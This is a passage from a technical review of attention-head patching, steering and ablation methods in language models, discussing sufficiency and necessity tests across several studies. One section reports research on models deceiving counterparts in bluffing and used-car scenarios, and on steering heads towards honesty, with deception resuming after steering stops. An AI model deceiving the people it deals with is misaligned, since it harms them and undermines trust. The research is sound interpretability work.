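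Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, rank heads by their effect on the whole answer. They start with two prompts that differ in one word, such as "Talk in prose" and "Talk in verse", and let the model answer both. They then patch one head in the prose run with its values from the verse prompt and compute

score = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

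The probabilities cover every token of each answer. Because both answers are fixed texts, no human or other model has to judge new text for each head. The method also avoids the donor problem, since the two prompts line up word for word.

They tested the top-ranked heads by steering, which in its most common form adds a fixed vector to the heads' outputs instead of replacing them. Across three models and three tasks (refusing requests, criticizing users' work and writing in verse), the average success rate was 40% for heads chosen by patching, 34% for heads chosen by how well a simple classifier could detect the behaviour from them, and 27% for random heads. These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong, so the best settings did much better.

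On one task, steering a random 3% of heads in one model made the answers more critical every time at some steering strengths, so random heads could do as well as any others. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave open whether the same heads matter for a single token and for a long answer.

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, rank heads by the first token and then score full solutions to mathematics problems. They compare the opening tokens of a model's correct and incorrect answers. In one case, correct answers tended to begin with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. If p₊ and p₋ are the frequencies of the opening tokens in the two groups, and δ is what steering a head adds to the residual stream, the head's score is

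score = (p₊ − p₋)ᵀ W_U δ

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final state into logits. A high score means that steering the head favours openings that precede correct answers.

Steering eight heads chosen this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 65.0% to 83.7%. Steering only the top head raised it to 75.1%. On harder problems, steering the chosen heads raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%.

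A ranking based on one token can therefore find heads that improve whole answers. This doesn't conflict with the factual-recall results, because a model that starts with "New" may still not recall the rest of the name, while starting with "To find the total" commits it to a calculation it can usually carry out. The steered model did tend to open with "To" and work through the problem in a few lines.

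The opening word might explain most of the gain. In the Llama configuration the researchers chose in their layer comparison, all eight heads are in the last layer. Their output can't change the stored keys and values, so they can affect the solution only through the tokens the model generates. The steering equation has no step index, so it doesn't settle whether steering is applied once or at every step. Forcing the unsteered model to begin with "To" would show how much the heads add beyond that word. Without that control, the subtitle's claim to find where reasoning "lives" is stronger than the evidence supports.

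In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) patched heads throughout a sentence. They built five settings in which a model can gain by deceiving someone, including a bluffing card game and a used-car sale. They sampled 50 continuations after different sentences of the model's reasoning and found sentences that raised the chance of a deceptive outcome by more than 30 percentage points. For each one, they also took an honest sentence the model had written after the same text.

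They then copied the heads' activations from the honest sentence across the whole deceptive sentence and measured how far the deceptive sentence's probability fell. They chose the smallest top-ranked set that halved the average probability per token in the card game, then kept that set unchanged when testing new card games and the other four settings. The sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total.

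The average probability per token fell by 45.5% to 75.4% in new card games and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other settings. Patching random sets of equally many heads over the same sentences usually lowered it by less than 15%. Donors from unrelated deceptive sentences also lowered it less than the honest donors did in every model. The controls covered as many tokens as the main patch, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

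This measure is only weak evidence of how the model would behave. Halving the probability of each token makes a particular 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still deceive using different words. Patching from any donor sentence with different wording might also make the original sentence less likely. A stricter control would patch from a second deceptive sentence written after the same text. If this reduced the original sentence's probability as much as patching from the honest one did, the effect would have little to do with honesty.

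The effect was smaller when the researchers let one of the models write freely. Steering the chosen heads towards honesty for only the first 50 tokens reduced the share of deceptive outcomes from 63.0% to 51.9%. The researchers point out that the model can return to deception once the steering ends. Steering for longer might have reduced deception further, but it would no longer have tested the sentence where the model seemed to commit itself.

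### Comparing the two schedules

None of these studies tests one fixed set of heads under both schedules. Merrill and Srivastava come closest, but they also changed the intervention from patching to steering and the measure from sentence probability to outcomes. A direct comparison would hold the heads, prompts and length limit constant and score both the first token and the full answer.

| First-token patch | Sustained patch | Likely explanation |
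|---|---|---|
| Changes the whole answer | Changes the whole answer | The first step is enough to redirect the answer |
| Changes only the first token | Changes the whole answer | Later steps use the heads again, or repeated pushes override the prompt |
| Changes nothing | Changes the whole answer | The model chooses its answer later, or many small pushes add up |
| Changes the whole answer | Produces broken text | The donor's values don't fit the later steps |
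| Changes nothing | Changes nothing | The set is too small, or the information takes another route |

Patching the later steps one at a time helps with the third row. If the model states its answer at step 4 and patching only that step changes it, the first-token patch came too early. If no single-step patch changes the answer but patching a long window does, the heads probably have a small effect that accumulates.

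Sustained patching is a weaker test of a single decision because each step is another chance to change the outcome. If patching succeeds over 50 steps, we don't know which steps mattered, or whether the model would have kept to the new answer without further patching. A successful first-token patch shows that one intervention, at a known point, was enough.

Patching every head at every step with a step-aligned donor's values is guaranteed to succeed. New tokens can receive information from earlier text only through attention heads, so nothing from the target's prompt can reach the answer, and the model reproduces the donor's text. Patching eight heads is far from this extreme, but adding heads and steps moves the experiment towards it.

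Patching at more steps also makes the controls more likely to change the answer. If patching random heads has a 1% chance of changing the answer at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one change over 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. A chosen set that changes 45% of answers over 50 steps is barely better than a random set patched for the same 50 steps, although a random set patched once would change only 1%. Controls that use random heads, bottom-ranked heads or unrelated donors should therefore patch at the same steps as the main experiment.

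## When the sufficiency and necessity tests disagree

A set of heads can pass the patching test and fail the removal test, or the reverse, even when the experiment has no errors. Suppose a model can produce a behaviour through either of two pairs of heads, so the output is (A AND B) OR (C AND D). Depending on which heads the researcher tests, this circuit can produce all four combinations of passing or failing the two tests.

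| Heads tested | Restored in the bad run | Corrupted in the good run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Behaviour appears | Behaviour disappears | Sufficient and necessary |
| A, B | Behaviour appears | Behaviour remains | Sufficient, not necessary |
| A, C | No change | Behaviour disappears | Necessary, not sufficient |
| A | No change | Behaviour remains | Neither |

Suppose a model produces a behaviour if either heads A and B or heads C and D are intact. Restoring A and B is enough to produce the behaviour, but corrupting them doesn't remove it because C and D maintain it. Corrupting A and C removes the behaviour because it breaks both pairs, but restoring only those two heads doesn't bring it back because neither pair is complete. Head A alone looks irrelevant in both tests, although it contributes as much as any other head. In real models, backup heads, general damage to the model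 and the choice of scores can produce the same test results.

### Both tests succeed: the evidence-counting study

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used both tests in their search for heads. They gave Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 heads, prompts containing 200 letters, each a B or a C, followed by 50 As and a request to answer "various" or "successful". They varied the balance of Bs and Cs, which served as the evidence, and kept the surrounding wording the same. Neither answer is correct, but the model's preference between them shifts when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. This shift is the count effect.

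Two scores measure what a set of heads contributes to the count effect:

shrink = 1 − |count effect after ablation| / |count effect|

match = 1 − |count effect − shift produced by patching| / |count effect|

Ablation sets the heads' outputs at the last position to zero. Patching replaces those outputs with their average over runs with the other count, and match is averaged over both directions. If the count effect is 2.0 and ablation leaves 0.3, shrink is 0.85. A patch that shifts the preference by 1.6 has a match of 0.8, and so does one that shifts it by 2.4, because overshooting lowers match as much as undershooting does. Overshooting also lowers shrink, whereas Saha Roy's necessity score keeps rising when the preference reverses.

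The search first ranks heads by how much the count raises or lowers their direct push towards one answer over the other. It keeps the top 192, tests each alone, and keeps the best 48. It then builds a set of up to 12 heads, adding at each step the head that most improves the set's average of shrink and match. Li and colleagues ran the search separately for four orderings of the letters. The random sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.

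| Ordering | Count effect | Heads selected | Shrink | Match | Random shrink | Random match (one direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Shuffled | 3.184 | 7 (average) | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 | 0.061 |

The selected heads do far better than random ones in every ordering, and in three orderings they pass the paper's thresholds of 0.85 for shrink and 0.70 for match. When the Cs come first, even 12 heads leave about a third of the count effect in place, and both scores were still rising when the search reached its limit.

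The near-perfect result for the first ordering's single head is for an effect of only 0.239 logits. Every ordering except the shuffled one also compares only one fixed pair of prompts, so repeating the runs adds no new examples. A better check kept the heads fixed and changed the counts, for example to 25 and 175. Over three new pairs of counts, shrink averaged 0.61 to 0.84 and match averaged 0.69 to 0.87.

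Changing the order of the letters had a larger effect. The 12 heads chosen with the Cs first had a match of 0.96 when the Bs came first, but the one head chosen with the Bs first had a match of 0.13 when the Cs came first. A later comparison used eight heads from each ordering, and their match on the other orderings ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A negative match means the patch left the model further from the expected shift than it was without the patch. A set of heads can therefore pass both tests on one ordering and fail on another.

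Li and colleagues also repeated the search with different weights on the two scores. The table gives averages over the four orderings. Overlap is the number of heads that a set shares with the balanced set, divided by the number of heads in at least one of the two sets.

| What the search rewards | Shrink | Match | Overlap with balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match only | 0.725 | 0.895 | 0.65 |
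| Both equally | 0.836 | 0.868 | 1.00 |
| Shrink only | 0.890 | 0.645 | 0.58 |

Heads chosen only for the effect of removing them partly differ from those chosen by a search that balances removal and recovery, and they do worse at recovery. The balanced search does nearly as well on each measure as a search on that measure alone. If a researcher ranks heads by ablation and the top set then fails a patching test, part of the disagreement may therefore come from the ranking.

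To test whether the heads matter for ordinary language, Li and colleagues wrote sets of 16 short reports about two opposite states, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed". The task was to determine whether more reports supported one state than the other. Each state's name appeared equally often, so counting words couldn't give the answer. The model was right 77.2% of the time.

| Eight heads removed | Shrink | Match | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
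|---|---|---|---|
| Selected on the reports | 0.734 | 0.766 | 15.2 |
| Selected on letter prompts | 0.428 | 0.463 | 8.2 |
| Random, same layers | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.8 |

The middle row comes from heads selected only on letter prompts that asked for "yes" or "no". Removing them lowers accuracy about ten times as much as removing random heads, and the loss is about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. In a larger follow-up with three models, removing similar sets lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 8.6 points. Since the letter prompts and the reports both ask for "yes" or "no", the shared heads may weigh evidence or may only help to write the answer. Li and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these two possibilities. Letter prompts with a different pair of answers would help to distinguish them.

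Li and colleagues also warn that a high match doesn't prove that the selected heads form a self-sufficient subnetwork, because the patch leaves every other component running. For example, the single head in the first row of the orderings table is in the eleventh of 24 layers, so 13 more layers process its output. Other components also have to process the letters before the head can use them. When Li and colleagues intervened on the same sets of heads at the letters instead of at the last position, shrink was at most 0.059 and match was close to zero. They therefore use "sufficiency" only as a name for the patching result.

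### Sufficient but not necessary: duplicates and backup heads

When patching a set of heads changes the answer but removing it doesn't, other components can usually supply the same information. Some are duplicates that are always active. Others are backup heads, which change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. In the classic case, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, and the backup name movers took over much of the copying. Patching leaves no such loss for the backups to make up for, because the patched heads still write a strong signal.

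One way to tell backups from duplicates is to repeat the ablation while holding all later heads at their outputs from the intact run. Suppose a margin of 6.0 falls to 5.0 when a head is ablated, but to 2.0 when the later heads are also held fixed. The head was contributing 4.0, and the later heads made up 3.0 of it. If the margin falls to 5.0 in both cases, the later heads weren't compensating, and a duplicate is the more likely explanation.

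Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup head. Before computing logits, a transformer rescales the final residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head makes the stream 10% smaller, the rescaling makes everything left in it about 11% larger. If that head supplied 1.0 of a margin of 6.0, removing it would lower the margin by only 0.44, because the remaining 5.0 grows to 5.56.

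In a small 2026 forum study of Qwen1.5-1.8B, the same ablation had very different effects on two similar prompts. The first prompt lists four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango), then counts off the first three in order, leaving the model to name mango. The second counts off mango instead of orange, so the correct answer is orange. Copying layer 12's attention output from the first run into the second recovered 79.9% of the margin. Zeroing that output in the first run left 92.6% of the margin intact, so it looked sufficient but not necessary. But zeroing it in the second run moved the margin for mango over orange from −10.72 to +0.08, so the model no longer preferred orange, the correct answer.

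A likely reason is that the first prompt has an easier solution. Its count follows the order of the original list, so the model can get "mango" by continuing the list. Continuing the list also gives "mango" in the second prompt, where it is wrong, so the model needs another way to find the answer. In the ablation, erasing the layer's output alone gave a recovery of 0.54 in the second run, about two-thirds of what the patch achieved. Much of the apparent sufficiency may therefore come from removing support for "orange". This example uses only one pair of prompts, so it doesn't establish a general result.

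Text that the model has already written can also make heads look unnecessary. Saha Roy cut off the model's reasoning shortly before it wrote a diagnosis code and forced it to name one immediately. Ablating 16 mid-layer heads over the preceding 64 tokens destroyed the model's preference for the right first letter in this forced answer. When Saha Roy applied the same ablation but kept the original text up to the code, the preference fell by only 23% as much. The model had written that text with the heads intact, so later heads could probably still get much of the information from it. A complete necessity test would have the model regenerate the intervening text with the heads ablated.

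The two tests can also seem to disagree because they change the heads' output by different amounts. Patching replaces a value that supports one answer with a value that supports the other, while mean-ablation only moves it to the midpoint. If a set of heads contributes +2 to the margin in one run and −2 in the other, patching changes the margin by 4 and mean-ablation changes it by 2. Patching may therefore flip the answer when mean-ablation does not.

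This probably explains much of the result in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026). Blicharz and Grunwald trained a linear classifier to recognize AI-written text from 9,216 internal values of BERT, an older language model. They then selected 53 to 92 of these values and, for human-written texts, replaced them with values from AI-written texts. The classifier's verdict changed to "AI" in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, depending on which model had written the AI texts. This was 10 to 16 times the rate for random values. Mean-ablating the selected values left accuracy largely intact. They conclude that the signal is redundant, easy to inject and hard to erase.

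Backups can't be involved here, because BERT doesn't run again after the patch. The classifier adds up weighted values, and since half of the texts were human-written, mean-ablation moves its score about half as far as a swap does. The patch also left the verdict unchanged in more than 90% of cases, so "sufficient" is too strong. Both results are consistent with the selected values carrying a modest share of the signal. Selecting far more values should increase both effects.

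### Necessary but not sufficient

Removing heads can destroy a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the information that distinguishes two prompts. For example, removing the 40 bottom-ranked heads for the first letter of a diagnosis code destroyed most of the margin, but patching them gave a negative recovery, so they failed the sufficiency test.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tested sufficiency in isolation. The experiment uses six frozen layers of Gemma 4 31B and a small trained interface that feeds them bit strings instead of text. Bektursun singled out four of the 192 heads in these layers because they attend strongly to matching words in English and were among the most damaging to remove on at least one of four bit-string tasks. Zeroing different sets of heads gave the following error rates, where guessing would give 0.50.

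| Task | All heads kept | Four named heads removed | Only the four named heads kept | Only four random heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Associative recall (finding an item's partner) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Binary addition and a cellular automaton | 0.27 for both | 0.45–0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On every task except associative recall, the four heads are necessary but not sufficient on their own. On these tasks, testing the four heads alone can't show whether they contribute more than random heads, because the error rate was also 0.49 to 0.50 with all 192 heads removed. If a task also needs other heads, four heads that do half of the computation could have the same 0.50 error rate as four that do none. Adding the remaining heads back in random groups, with and without these four, would be more informative.

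Bektursun also tested whether single heads were sufficient by patching each one from a donor run into a run with a different bit string. None of the patches made the model produce the donor run's bits more often than chance. On the copying task, patching head 28 of layer 27 didn't change the output, even though removing it had raised the error rate by 0.244 in a separate test. The head may write something that is the same for every string, such as a signal about the format, which zeroing would delete but patching would preserve. Bektursun didn't patch the four heads together, so they might still be jointly sufficient.

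In the physics study, Mishra and colleagues found that removing four heads cancelled the model's sensitivity to irrelevant details, and they describe the heads as necessary. To test sufficiency, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether a problem would be sensitive. They then added the direction this classifier uses, rather than the heads' activations, to the model's state on 30 stable problems. The test failed, because even at twice its normal strength the direction made only 36.7% of the problems sensitive. This shows that the classifier's direction is not enough to produce the behaviour reliably, but it is only weak evidence about the heads, which may add something quite different to the model's state.

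Mishra and colleagues came closer to a patching test by copying activations from five sensitive problems into 20 stable ones. Sensitivity rose by at least 0.3 nats in 86 of the 100 pairs, and by 3.56 nats on average. This suggests that the copied activations can transfer the behaviour, although activations from any other problem might also disturb the model's confidence. Copying activations from other stable problems would show how much of the increase comes from disturbance. No one has patched the four heads themselves, so their sufficiency is untested.

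### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Bektursun's four heads fail both tests on associative recall. Removing them raised the error rate only from 0.05 to 0.07, and keeping only those four left the model close to guessing. The simplest explanation is that the heads don't matter for this task, although a head that does matter can also fail both tests. Head A in the opening example isn't sufficient because it needs B, and it isn't necessary because C and D can replace the pair.

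An earlier test on the same task suggests that at least one of the four heads contributes to it. Zeroing head 2 of layer 27 on its own raised the error rate by 0.097, more than removing all four heads did later. Bektursun attributes the difference to retraining the interface, which can lead the same frozen layers to solve the task through different heads. Whether a head is necessary can therefore depend on how the rest of the system uses it.

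Overwriting this head with its values from another run also lowered accuracy from 94% to 56%, while overwriting a comparison head changed nothing. If this test used the same interface as the removal of all four, wrong information from the head does much more harm than no information. Li and Janson's distinction between deleting information and spoofing it applies here, because other heads can replace a missing signal but may not be able to override a false one. A set of heads that fails both tests may still be part of the mechanism, so it is worth testing together with other candidates before being discarded.

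### The dispute over isolation tests

Saha Roy holds that ablation can show that a set of heads is necessary, but that testing sufficiency requires a context in which the model makes a different decision. By this standard, keeping only the selected heads on the original prompt does not properly test sufficiency, because that prompt already favours the answer and whatever the researcher leaves running, such as the MLPs or the earlier positions, may supply part of it. When the heads are copied into another patient's summary, they have to overcome the rest of the model, which favours a different first letter by a median of 8.7 nats.

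Such a test is stricter when the new context favours a different answer more strongly. When Saha Roy tested the choice between two similar codes, the other patient's run was almost undecided, with a median preference of 0.4 nats, and favoured the competing character in only 54% of cases. Eight heads had a recovery of 0.69, about the same as the 0.67 for first letters, but they had a much weaker preference to overcome. Saha Roy therefore describes this result as a measure of how far the heads move an undecided context.

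Isolation also puts the model in an unusual state. Keeping only eight of Qwen3-14B's 1,600 heads would mean replacing the outputs of all the others, and later layers have never processed such a mix of original and replaced outputs. If the model then fails to produce the output, the cause could be the damage from these replacements rather than a missing part of the circuit, as it could in Bektursun's test.

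The argument for isolating the heads is that patching can't show how much they rely on the rest of the model. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives an example from ESM2-8M, a small transformer that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine. When the researchers hid the first amino acid, the model predicted methionine for 57 of 63 varied sequences, including random ones.

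The search found two central heads, one in the first layer and one in the last. The last-layer head reads a marker at the start of the sequence and writes a signal for methionine. Alone, the last-layer head restored the prediction in 5% of sequences and the first-layer head in 50%. Together they restored it in every sequence. Adding their separate outputs, so that the last-layer head couldn't use the first-layer head's output, restored it in only 15%. The pair therefore behaves like an AND gate, in which the first-layer head helps the last-layer head find the marker.

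This result depended on where the researchers removed the other components. At first they removed them only at the hidden position, so the full model still processed the start marker. When they removed components at every position, the most common minimal set became the last layer's attention and the MLPs of three early layers. These MLPs had also been necessary in the first test, but it did not show this because they were still running at the marker. Researchers who report an isolation result should therefore state which positions they ablated.

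The isolated circuit predicted methionine at the first position even more strongly than the full model did, so by the usual measure it was more than sufficient. But when the researchers hid an amino acid further along the protein, the circuit still predicted methionine 41% of the time, while the full model never did. The rest of the model normally outweighs the methionine signal at those positions. An isolation test that covered only the first position would have missed this difference, so it helps to include cases where the behaviour should not occur.

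In repetitive sequences, such as a long run of the amino acid alanine, the model predicts the repeated amino acid and ranks methionine second. Jedryszek and Crook also tried copying the last-layer head's output into these sequences from ones where the model predicts methionine, but the prediction never changed. The head therefore fails the patching test for sufficiency, even though it is part of a circuit that is sufficient in isolation.

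The paper describes this patch as artificially strengthening the methionine circuit and takes its failure as evidence that competition from other circuits decides the outcome. But the paper's measurements show that the methionine signal is about equally strong whichever amino acid the model predicts. As the researchers lengthened an alanine chain, the logit for methionine stayed nearly constant while the logit for alanine rose, overtaking it after nine or ten residues. The head was probably writing almost the same signal before the patch, so the patch added little. Doubling the head's output would test the claim about competition more directly.
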